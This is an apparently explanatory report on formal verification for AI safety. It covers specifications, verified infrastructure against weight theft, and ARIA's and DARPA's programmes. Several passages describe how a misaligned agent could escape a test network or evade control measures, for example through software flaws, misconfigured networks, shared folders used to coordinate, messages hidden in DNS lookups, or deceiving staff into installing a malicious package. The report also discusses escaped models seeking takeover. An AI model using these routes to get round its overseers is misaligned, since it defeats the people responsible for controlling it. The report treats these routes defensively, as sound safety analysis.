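An existing program can also serve as the second specification. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon spent four years building a verified replacement for one of its authorisation engines, which decide whether to allow a request. The new engine had to behave just like the old one, so the team could compare the two. Even with this comparison and a proof, testing and validation took a third of the effort. Matching the old engine also preserves any of its behaviour that people never wanted.

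### What people can judge

Several of these methods end with a person making a decision, and how well they decide depends on what they see. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user about one of those inputs, such as whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. A user who answers no rules out every program that keeps repeats, without reading any code. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

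People do much worse when they have to judge the specification itself. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things may change over time. Each specification limited how a team could move in a simple game of capture the flag, and participants had to work out whether every plan that obeyed it would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling every one valid would have scored about 50%.

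Participants tended to approve specifications, including bad ones. When the rules allowed a plan that lost the game, they were wrong more often than right. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Most participants had no such background, so professional reviewers may do better than the average participant. But the game was tiny compared with any system people would want to verify.

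An obvious remedy is to translate specifications back into plain language. Siu and colleagues tested a simple form of this by showing some participants the rules in English instead of symbols, but it made no significant difference. Working out what a rule permits seems to be harder than understanding its words. A reader can understand "every number in the output is in both lists" and still not notice that it allows an empty output. Translation may work better for catching a misread request, as when an AI reports that it will delete every number that repeats. A separate model should translate the specification, since the model that wrote it might describe the intended rule instead of the one it wrote.

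The two studies set different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that reviewers should see examples and counterexamples as well as formulas. Examples help even specialists. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers with backgrounds in logic turned dangerous traffic situations from a driving-safety standard into formulas. They used a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows, and revised any formula whose examples did not match what they intended.

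ARIA plans to build such methods into its Safeguarded AI programme. It expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so it wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also wants tools that help people work out what they want, including when each person has only part of the knowledge. Its most ambitious aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. ARIA reports no measurements of how much the tools improve people's judgement. TiCoder's results make it plausible that people can check small programs this way, but they do not show that anyone could do the same for a whole operating system.

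### From parsers to general assistants

A specification is easier to write and check when people have already agreed on what the system should do.

| System | Where the specification can come from | What is hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The published file or message format | What to do with malformed or hostile input |
| Cryptographic protocol | A published standard and definitions of secrecy | Everything an attacker might do or observe |
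| Operating system | Manuals and existing systems | How many features interact, and what other programs rely on |
| Grid controller | Engineering limits and regulations | How the grid behaves, and which risks are acceptable |
| General assistant | No agreed source | What counts as harm across all possible requests |

For a parser, the specification can replace handwritten code. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the written standard for a message format into a special-purpose language. A verified tool then generates the parser from that description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. The agents can still misread the standard, but tests can expose this because people broadly agree on which messages are valid. A harder problem is input that the standard did not anticipate, like the file with a stated length of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

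The calculations in a cryptographic protocol are also easy to specify, because standards set them out line by line. Secrecy is harder to specify, because it depends on what the attacker can do. Spectre showed that experts can overlook a whole class of things an attacker can observe for years. But once researchers discover an attack, they can add it to the attacker model, and many projects can use the improved version.

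An operating system serves too many purposes for a short formula to capture. Its designers must specify each service and how the services affect one another, and other programs may rely on undocumented behaviour. Some useful properties are much simpler, such as the requirement that no program can read another's memory without permission, which applies to every service and takes only a few lines to state.

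A grid controller needs a model of how the grid responds, and people must also choose between competing aims. They must decide whether the controller should cut off a factory or a suburb when there is too little power, and how much customers should pay to make a blackout half as likely. Engineers can't settle these questions by testing the formula against examples, because the people affected may disagree about the right answer. ARIA wants groups of stakeholders to deliberate on acceptable risks and is looking for fair ways to combine their preferences. One type of specification it describes would cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

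A general assistant has all these problems and no fixed task. *Agents as Software* (2026) calls the programming of AI agents "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified". It proposes logics for stating what agents may do, in which ordinary language or a neural component could define some of the terms. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" could then have a precise structure, but a proof about it would inherit the component's mistakes about what is harmful. Rules about particular actions are much easier to specify. One example is that the assistant never sends a payment without the user's approval, which ordinary software outside the assistant can enforce.

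### Does specification separate the two approaches?

Specification may not be the main thing that makes proving an AI safe harder than using AI to prove other systems safe, because proofs about AI can fall short even when people can say exactly what they want. Proofs did succeed for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The requirement for the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers was just as clear, but short proofs about them gave weak bounds. A language model is far larger than either, so a proof about its behaviour could be too difficult even if everyone agreed on the specification.

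Ordinary software can also be very hard to verify. People can state precisely what it would mean for Linux to have no memory errors, but nobody has been able to prove that it has none. A small neural network that controls an aircraft is easier both to specify and to verify than a large operating system that contains no AI.

Specification is the more fundamental barrier for general assistants, because there is no agreed definition of harm for them. For narrower AI systems, the size of the network or the quality of the world model may matter more. The claim is right about the systems that worry AI safety researchers most, but too simple for the two approaches as a whole. It may become more accurate with time, because AI is quickly reducing the work needed to prove properties of software, while the best measured improvement in people's ability to say what they want comes from 15 developers answering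 questions about short programs.

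## Would verified infrastructure make advanced AI less dangerous?

Verified infrastructure would make advanced AI somewhat less dangerous, because it would block many of the ways an AI system, or a person using one, can break into computers. It would not stop attacks that rely on deceiving people or on using access that someone has granted. How much it helps depends on which components people verify first.

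### From software flaws to AI risk

The argument for verifying infrastructure has four steps:

1. Capable AI systems find and exploit flaws in software.
2. A proof removes a whole class of flaws from the program it covers, so even a very capable attacker can't find one there.
3. With fewer flaws to exploit, attackers find it harder to steal an AI model or disrupt critical services, and an AI finds it harder to spread to computers that it was never meant to use.
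4. Theft, misuse and loss of control therefore become less likely, or at least slower.

There is good evidence for the first step. Meserole (2026), in testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that the latest models' abilities follow a long-term trend rather than a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and they were largely right. The test is an imperfect measure of hacking ability, but repairing software involves finding flaws, which is also much of the work of exploiting them.

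AI also gives attackers more code to search. In the thesis for ARIA's publicly funded programme, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to check it has not kept pace.

Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability, so he considers any complex system without a proof of safety very likely to be unsafe. The argument doesn't depend on AI finding every vulnerability, since an attacker only has to find one serious flaw before somebody repairs it.

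The second step holds for any flaw that the specification rules out, as long as the trusted base is sound. The third step is harder to assess because theft, sabotage and escape each involve more than software.

### Protecting a model from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed to prevent the theft of weights, even by a highly capable state. They would run trained models but not train new ones. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect some of them with data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction), and formally verify the protocols that carry data between zones. They would also leave out every feature the data center doesn't need, so there is less to verify.

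Some useful properties of such a building are easy to specify. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and every outgoing message passes through a gateway with this specification:

in any one day, the gateway sends out at most one gigabyte.

A thief who controlled every computer behind the gateway would then need 1,000 days to send out the weights. Engineers could prove that the gateway enforces the limit even if they didn't understand the model or the thief's methods.

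A popular commercial service couldn't accept that limit. A million five-kilobyte replies a day add up to five gigabytes, and a thief who hid pieces of the weights in all of them could copy the full set in 200 days. RAND acknowledges a similar trade-off. Its design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says engineers could build them today with proven technology, but it recommends beginning with detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system remains untested.

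Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, focuses on ordinary services. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), its researchers want to build the software that delivers a language model's answers to users, with machine-checked guarantees that it works correctly. Customers may share a graphics processor, so a flaw in the software could expose one customer's queries to another. A different flaw could let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments depend on. The project began only recently.

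A rival may be able to do without the weights by stealing the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of theft. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a thief who obtained the right techniques could save years of work.

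These techniques are often simple enough to explain in a conversation, so a gateway that measures the volume of data gives little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain them. The experts they consulted thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in staffing and procedures. An employee might also reveal a secret by accident at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it, which restricts how researchers work and talk to one another.

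### Critical services and escaped models

Dougherty accepts that protecting infrastructure is a public good with or without advanced AI. He argues that advanced AI changes how much protection is worth buying. An electricity company might reasonably decline to pay for defences much stronger than it needs against human hackers, but the same defences could be worthwhile if they slowed an escaped model that was trying to take control. He claims only that they would make a takeover harder and slower.

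Omohundro hopes that if people can prove that the hardware running an AI is secure, they can use that hardware to limit how much computing the AI receives and whether it can copy itself. A critic replied that a misaligned AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, so securing everyone else's computers would be a partial solution at best.

Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem. His final arrangement would require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before then is the riskiest. To find hidden systems, he suggests networks of sensors proven to transmit nothing unless they detect a specified event. Rival countries might then allow inspection without revealing their other secrets. But the countries would have to agree on such a system and install it widely, which a proof can't make them do.

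The critic's point matters most once an AI has escaped. A verified boundary around a data centre can restrict a model inside it, but not a copy running on an ordinary rented server, although verified software elsewhere may still protect the systems that the copy attacks. Developers therefore gain more control by verifying the systems a model must pass through to escape than by verifying the same amount of software chosen at random.

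### Does verification favour the defender?

Advocates often say that proofs favour defenders, while bug-finding tools help both attackers and defenders. Ammann argues that a coding assistant that helps a developer find and fix a bug is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit it. She thinks verified software could plausibly end the contest between the two sides. Galois, which sells formal-methods services, argues similarly in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that security might no longer depend on "racing to patch the next vulnerability" if verification becomes practical at scale.

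Bug-finding helps defenders more than this argument suggests, because developers can search their own code before they release it. Meserole cites Mozilla's account of hardening Firefox with Anthropic's red team. If attackers later use the same tool, the developers will already have fixed the flaws it found.

An attacker may find flaws that the developer's own search missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search finds a random 90% of them. The developer repairs 90. The attacker then searches the repaired program and finds about nine of the remaining ten, though one may be enough for an attack. If the developer proved that no such flaws remained, even an attacker with a better search tool would find none.

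Attackers can also use proof software. A tool that tries to prove a program safe may instead find an input that makes the program fail. The developer can use that input to fix the program, but an attacker who runs the tool on published code first can use it to break in. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only from completed proofs about software that people use.

Defenders also have more to cover. Take a company with 100 programs exposed to the internet, where a break-in through any one of them would be enough. If each has an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can find and exploit, the chance of a break-in is

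1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If engineers verify 90 of the programs and the proofs exclude every such flaw, only ten can fail:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If better AI raises the chance for each unverified program from 2% to 20%, the chance of a break-in rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The 90 proofs still hold, so the attacker targets the other ten programs. Real flaws aren't independent, since many programs share libraries, but the example shows why partial verification can lose its value as attackers improve.

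If the company instead puts all 100 programs on one side of a boundary and its valuable data on the other, an attacker who breaks into any of the programs must still get through the boundary. Proving the boundary secure may then do more good than proving 90 of the programs secure. DARPA's HACMS programme relied on this idea when it gave hackers control of an unverified copy of Linux next to a verified kernel.

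This works only if there is no way around the boundary. For example, software that runs a language model has to load the weights, so engineers can't protect the weights by putting that software on the other side of the boundary. They have to verify it, limit what it can send out, or accept the risk that it contains a flaw. If Irving's forecasts about proofs for compilers and Linux come true, defenders would have far fewer unverified components to work around.

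A proof also protects only the organisations that install the verified program. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* identifies open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities, as particularly vulnerable. It asks Congress to fund support for them. A water company that is slow to install patches will probably be slow to replace its old software with a verified version. After the replacement, however, it should need fewer urgent patches, which would help an organisation with few security staff.

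Verification favours defenders when they can prove the right property of a boundary that attackers can't avoid. The advantage is much weaker across a large collection of old software, where attackers can target any unverified component.

### How security specialists rank it

Security specialists consider formal verification important, but they rank other measures higher. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. A national policy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, better sharing of information about threats and incidents second, and rules for what AI agents may access third.

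Formal verification was not among the six most cost-effective measures, which included a shared library of security resources and incident response plans. This is understandable, since an organisation can write an incident plan in weeks but may have to redesign its software for a proof.

The agenda discloses that one contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a startup whose market could grow if people adopted some of the recommendations, including the one on formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the work. Formal verification also placed only ninth, which would be a modest result for someone trying to promote it.

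*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of research topics, each out of five, and multiplied the two to score each topic. The specialists favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents scored 19.7 out of 25, based on nine ratings. With so few ratings, small differences between topics mean little. But the preference for monitoring makes sense, because a monitor may notice an agent misusing access that verified software correctly allows.

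### Is better software security an AI safety agenda?

Hatfield-Dodds agrees that software security is poor and that improving it would be great. He also thinks AI might change the economics of software enough for that to happen. But in an online discussion of guaranteed safe AI in early 2025, he said that improving software security is "not really an AI safety agenda". He later added that it can be part of one.

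One reply was that secure software helps AI control, a field that tries to prevent harm from an AI even if it is misaligned. Control researchers might restrict which files an agent can read, record its actions and require approval for some of them. A misaligned agent that found a flaw in the operating system could evade all of these controls. Verified software would make them more dependable, although researchers would still have to choose them well.

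Another participant gave an argument based on theft. Suppose a responsible developer builds a powerful, well-behaved AI and wants to use it to slow a dangerous race towards superintelligence. If another state steals a copy, it can use the same AI to defeat the plan. The participant thought that leading laboratories were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state, and concluded that computer security is inseparable from AI safety. Someone else pointed out that the argument holds even if superintelligence wouldn't be fatal or a pause isn't desirable, because almost any plan for using AI safely can fail if others steal the model.

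The argument from theft assumes that the developer's own AI is safe enough to use. If the AI is misaligned, keeping foreign spies away from it does not solve the main problem. The argument from control still applies if the security measures also restrict the AI inside the laboratory.

Both replies show that software security can contribute to AI safety, and it can do so even if guaranteed safe AI fails.

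### Harms that verified software leaves untouched

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, which are easy to confuse. He says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. Proving a program correct closes only the gap between specification and implementation, so an AI can still cause harm through the others.

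Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to email, a customer database and a payment system, and every program involved is verified.

- **Persuasion.** The agent could write to an employee and talk them into giving it a password. The email program would deliver the message correctly. Omohundro wants social mechanisms that people can prove resistant to manipulation, but that would require a reliable model of how people respond to what they read.
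- **Misuse through permitted channels.** A customer could ask the agent to write convincing messages for a fraud. The software would carry the request and the answer exactly as designed, without any break-in.
- **Bad goals.** If the agent may make payments of up to $10,000, it could make a hundred harmful ones of $9,000 each. A verified payment system would enforce the limit on each payment and still let $900,000 go.
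- **Human error.** An administrator could give the agent access to the wrong database. The access-control program would then enforce the mistake.

Better permissions could reduce some of these harms. The company could add a daily limit of $20,000, and a proof could show that no sequence of payments exceeds it. Somebody would first have to think of the limit, and the agent could still waste up to $20,000 a day. Persuasion is harder to restrict, because an agent that can't communicate with anyone is of little use to most companies.

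### How an AI agent could get out of a test

Suppose an AI developer tests its agents' hacking ability on a network that is meant to be cut off from the internet. An agent could still reach outside computers through a flaw in the code, a mistake in the settings, permissions it should not have, or a person it deceives. A proof would help much more against some of these routes than others.

A single break-in may combine several of these causes.

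| Cause | Example | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in code | Any software flaw that the agents exploited at Hugging Face | Removed the flaw, if the proof covered that program and that kind of flaw |
| Misconfiguration | Someone leaves the test network connected to the internet | Show before each test that its settings leave no path to outside systems |
| Stolen or excess permissions | Agents that should work separately can all write to one shared folder, and use it to plan an attack | Show that no agent can send anything to another, if someone has specified this |
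| Deceived people | Someone trusts and installs a malicious software package that an agent wrote | Very little, because the installation software does what its user asks |

The shared folder is the clearest opportunity for a proof. Isolation is a precise property, and engineers have proved versions of it for seL4. The proof would have to cover every place where one agent could leave data for another, including temporary files and outside websites. Agents might still communicate through a side channel, for example by slowing down a shared processor, but they could probably exchange much less data that way.

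Engineers can also use proof to check for misconfiguration, which correct software can't prevent. Network settings are precise rules about which machines may connect to each other, so a solver can search them for a path from the test to the outside world. Engineers would need a complete list of machines and would have to repeat the check whenever the settings changed. This would probably take much less work than verifying all the software in the test, because they would only have to model the connections.

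The engineers also have to choose the right property to prove. A filter might block every outside website but still allow requests to DNS, the internet's address directory, and an agent could hide a message in the address it asks for. Proving that the filter follows its rules wouldn't prevent this, because the rules allow those requests. The engineers would need to specify that no information reaches an unapproved computer by any route, including address lookups. That is harder to prove, and trying to prove it might reveal that the test depends on an outside service missing from the approved list.

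If an agent escapes its test environment, verified software at the organisation it attacks could block attacks that rely on flaws the proof rules out, but it would still accept a stolen password. A verified boundary around the test would protect every outside organisation, whatever its weaknesses. The better defence against a malicious package is to run newly installed software with very few permissions. A proof could then guarantee that the package stays within those permissions, even if nobody recognises it as malicious.

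## What have funders and regulators chosen to support?

Britain's ARIA set out to fund AI with guaranteed safety, and has since moved much of its money towards using AI to guarantee the safety of other systems. DARPA funds both. Regulators accept proofs about aircraft software, and the highest security certificates require some use of formal methods. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Cyber Resilience Act requires proofs.

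### ARIA's 2024 plan

ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In ARIA's 2024 thesis, he argued that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI but cannot show that none remains, and he wanted powerful AI to act only through a gatekeeper.

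His gatekeeper was a workflow built around a proof checker. Some AI models would help experts describe the relevant part of the world and write specifications. Others would search for proofs that a controller kept the probability of harm below a set limit. A separate training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that was easier to verify.

Dalrymple designed each strand of the programme to answer an objection:

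| Objection | Strand | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify what "safe" means in the real world | Tooling | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Training an AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive | Machine learning | A controller with proven limits on risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
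| Nobody would use such an AI | Applications | An organisation that relies on one in its daily operations |

He also hoped to change how countries and companies compete. Under his plan, they would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI. In his simplified model, their willingness depended on how many years they expected the restrictions to last and how much of unrestricted AI's economic value they expected to get in the meantime. He estimated that they currently expected 30 years and 3%, which made cooperation unattractive to everyone. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become a rational choice for each player if the others did too.

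These numbers were assumptions, but they explain why ARIA wanted a public demonstration. It hoped a working gatekeeper on an electricity grid would persuade governments and AI companies that they could wait without losing too much.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning strand's £18 million to one non-profit organisation. It first paid a few teams to develop full proposals. It set a final deadline of 1 October 2025, but cancelled the competition at about that time.

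Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He also thought he would probably not select a team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, he quickly agreed.

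ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new thesis in May 2026 that puts cybersecurity first. In it, ARIA attributes the change partly to faster AI progress and partly to the lower likelihood of a timely international consensus on gatekeepers. Dalrymple had not raised the second reason in the interview. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI.

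Dalrymple favoured cybersecurity because he expected AI to change society sooner than he once thought, and because people can try out new software faster than new physical systems. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires. He cited DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

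The change is weak evidence about whether guaranteed safe AI can work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand before any team had started the main research, so the strand neither succeeded nor failed. The lack of international consensus damages the original plan, because a gatekeeper can restrain only the AI systems whose developers use one, but it doesn't affect whether engineers could build a gatekeeper.

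Dalrymple expected the abilities to arrive anyway, which has proved only partly true. General models have become very good at proving theorems about programs. But the cancelled strand would also have trained models to build accurate world models and produced controllers designed to be verified. Success with software proofs doesn't show that AI companies will develop those abilities on their own. The cancellation also removes the main planned test of the objection that provably safe controllers would be uncompetitive.

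ARIA is still pursuing guaranteed safe AI. It still requires its tooling to represent physical systems with neural controllers and to store learned certificates for them. In its new thesis, ARIA envisages using controllers with runtime monitors and backups in energy, transport and medical devices once the tools improve, and it may open another call for applications in 2027. Like the original plan, the new one depends heavily on the AI itself. ARIA says that how much AI can help with formal methods depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and it is still asking whether to assume that they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

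### The £20 million cybersecurity call

In May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. It plans to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Much of the money is for computing, up to £200,000 per team in each eight-week cycle. Teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the work and choosing the next target.

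One target ARIA suggests is a replacement for the server side of SSH. A team might first verify the code that reads incoming messages and checks a user's login, then extend the proof until the program could replace existing SSH servers. ARIA also suggests verifying the software that runs AI models for customers, and verifying proof checkers, because AI systems searching for proofs will find any fault that makes a checker accept an invalid one.

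The regular attacks are good because they test the assumptions behind a proof, but they are short. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. ARIA's will have one week to attack the work of several teams, although it can study each system during the building phase. A failed attack in one cycle will therefore be weaker evidence of security than one in HACMS.

Even complete success would address only part of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of that cost comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers' products. It planned to start the first projects in September 2026 and finish in November 2027. Teams can still apply, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners.

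### Other programmes

DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a call for research proposals, describes formal methods as the agency's "preferred method" for making ordinary software resilient. It claims that formal methods, used judiciously, can eliminate virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities, but this is plausible only for vulnerabilities that the specification covers.

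DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme to help software engineers without specialist training design programs that are easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. The programme builds on an earlier project in which AI helped to write and maintain proofs. ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024) reports one of its contracts.

DARPA is also trying to get existing tools into use. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes two-year projects that DARPA and the armed services jointly fund on working military systems. The first is on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to MeriTalk. In smaller, 18-month projects, a red team will assess a system before and after engineers apply formal tools. If the engineers change little else, comparing the two assessments should show more clearly than HACMS did how much the formal methods contribute.

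Other DARPA programmes seek guarantees about AI itself. DARPA's *CLARA* describes combining machine learning with automated reasoning from the start, instead of attaching a reasoning tool to a finished language model. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as verifiability that is based on automated logical proofs and easy for people to understand. Each award funds a feasibility study and a proof of concept, with a limit of $2 million over two years (DARPA, 2026).

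DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a programme, AIQ, that tests whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI can do and when. Such a guarantee would help users rely on an AI, but would not by itself show that the AI is safe. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's contract to build and run tests for AIQ.

ARIA's *Funding* lists a second British programme, Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents deal with one another securely while respecting their users' wishes. Part of the programme seeks provable guarantees. The proofs would mostly be about the protocols agents use, so they could hold even if the agents were untrustworthy.

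Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, asked experts at an August 2026 workshop which designs for critical infrastructure can withstand AI failures. Its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) covers both "AI for formal methods and formal methods for AI". The organisers wanted plans with clear owners but did not announce any funding.

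| Programme | Approach | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA Safeguarded AI, tooling | Both | £18 million added after the change of course |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | AI for guaranteed safety | £20 million |
| ARIA Scaling Trust | Mostly AI for guaranteed safety | £49.8 million |
| DARPA PROVERS | AI for guaranteed safety | $6 million to BAE Systems |
| DARPA Capstone and smaller projects | Proofs about ordinary software, with or without AI | None |
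| DARPA CLARA | Guaranteed safe AI | Up to $2 million per award |
| DARPA AIQ | Guaranteed safe AI, in a loose sense | $3.7 million to Kitware |
| Idaho workshop | Both | None |

DARPA is applying proofs about ordinary software to a drone in service, while CLARA's researchers still have to show that their idea is feasible. This difference in stage is more informative than the contracts, because we can't tell from single contracts how much DARPA spends on each approach.

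On the philanthropic side, the non-profit Beneficial AI Foundation is helping with Signal Shot, which is also AI for guaranteed safety.

### Where rules accept or require proofs

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software. It sets objectives for developers, and software whose failure could cause a crash has to meet more of them. A supplement, DO-333, explains how developers can meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of certain reviews and tests. They must justify every assumption and show that the method never declares a false property true.

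DO-333 allows proof but does not require it. Developers still have to run tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft, since a proof about source code doesn't show how the program behaves on that hardware. DO-178C also calls for tracing code back to requirements, which has no obvious equivalent for neural network weights.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, have seven assurance levels. Level 6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy. Level 7 also requires a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. It does not require a proof about the code, so the seL4 proof exceeds it in that respect. Few products reach level 7. Those that have include data diodes, which are simple enough to specify almost completely.

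The EU's AI Act has no comparable requirement. Providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must test their systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, so a gatekeeper with a backup controller would fit the law well. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. A proof could serve as evidence in both cases, but the law doesn't require one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI doesn't require proofs either, but large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

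The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly and fix flaws that are discovered. A proof is meant to rule out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, but a manufacturer can meet the first duty without doing so. The European Commission may require security certificates for a few critical products, such as smartcards. An existing European certification scheme uses the Common Criteria, but the Commission could choose a level far below those that require formal models.

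The Act may still encourage verification indirectly. Its new duties shift some of the cost of bugs from customers to developers, so developers have more reason to pay for a cheap proof that prevents years of urgent repairs.

Governments can also demand proofs for the software they buy. DARPA has asked for advice on graduated levels of software assurance and how to build them into government purchasing, according to Bid Banana, a site that lists public tenders. With such levels, a purchasing department could require a full proof for one critical component and lighter checks for the rest.

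### Proof certificates between parties that distrust each other

A regulator usually has to trust a company's account of its product or a laboratory that inspects it. A proof certificate could replace part of that trust, because the regulator can check the certificate with its own software. Rival companies or countries could use the same method with each other. ARIA is interested in certificates that other organisations can rely on, but says techniques for sharing them securely need further work.

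Suppose a company claims that its AI agents can connect only to approved internet addresses. All their traffic passes through a filter program p. The company and the regulator first agree on a property S:

every connection that p allows goes to an address on list L.

The company and the regulator also need to agree on the list, on what counts as a connection and on a proof checker. The company then sends the program and the proof to the regulator, whose checker accepts the proof.

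The regulator now knows that p meets S, but the company might be running a different program. To check this, the regulator computes a fingerprint of p, a short number that in practice no other program shares. A security chip in the company's server computes the fingerprint of the program the server loads, then signs it together with a random number the regulator has just chosen. The random number stops the company from reusing an old signature. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the server started with the verified program.

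The proof must be about the same compiled program that the server loads, or the regulator must be able to compile the source code independently and get an identical program. Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so the company must send a new certificate each time.

If the company wants to keep p secret, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It would publish the fingerprint h and prove this statement:

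I know a program p and a proof that p meets S, and the fingerprint of p is h.

The regulator would learn that the program with fingerprint h is safe in the agreed sense, but would not see the program. The safety property has to stay public, or the regulator would not know what the company had proved.

The hardware is harder to trust than the proof. The chip signs with a secret key, and the company keeps the chip in its building. If its engineers could extract the key, they could sign any fingerprint they liked. If two rival countries used a chip that one of them had made, the other might also suspect a back door. They would need hardware that both could inspect, or chips from a maker that both trusted.

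The chip also provides evidence only about its own server. The company could connect some agents to the internet through another machine the regulator has never seen. Inspectors would therefore have to check the cables and count the machines, as they would without a proof. But with the certificate, they wouldn't have to read the program or take the company's word for how it works.

This method suits filters, spending limits and access controls, because people can agree on a formula for them. Rivals have no agreed formula for a safe language model, so they couldn't exchange certificates that their models are safe. A security chip could still sign a fingerprint of a model's weights, which would let a regulator confirm that a company was running the model the regulator had tested, even without any proof about how it behaves.
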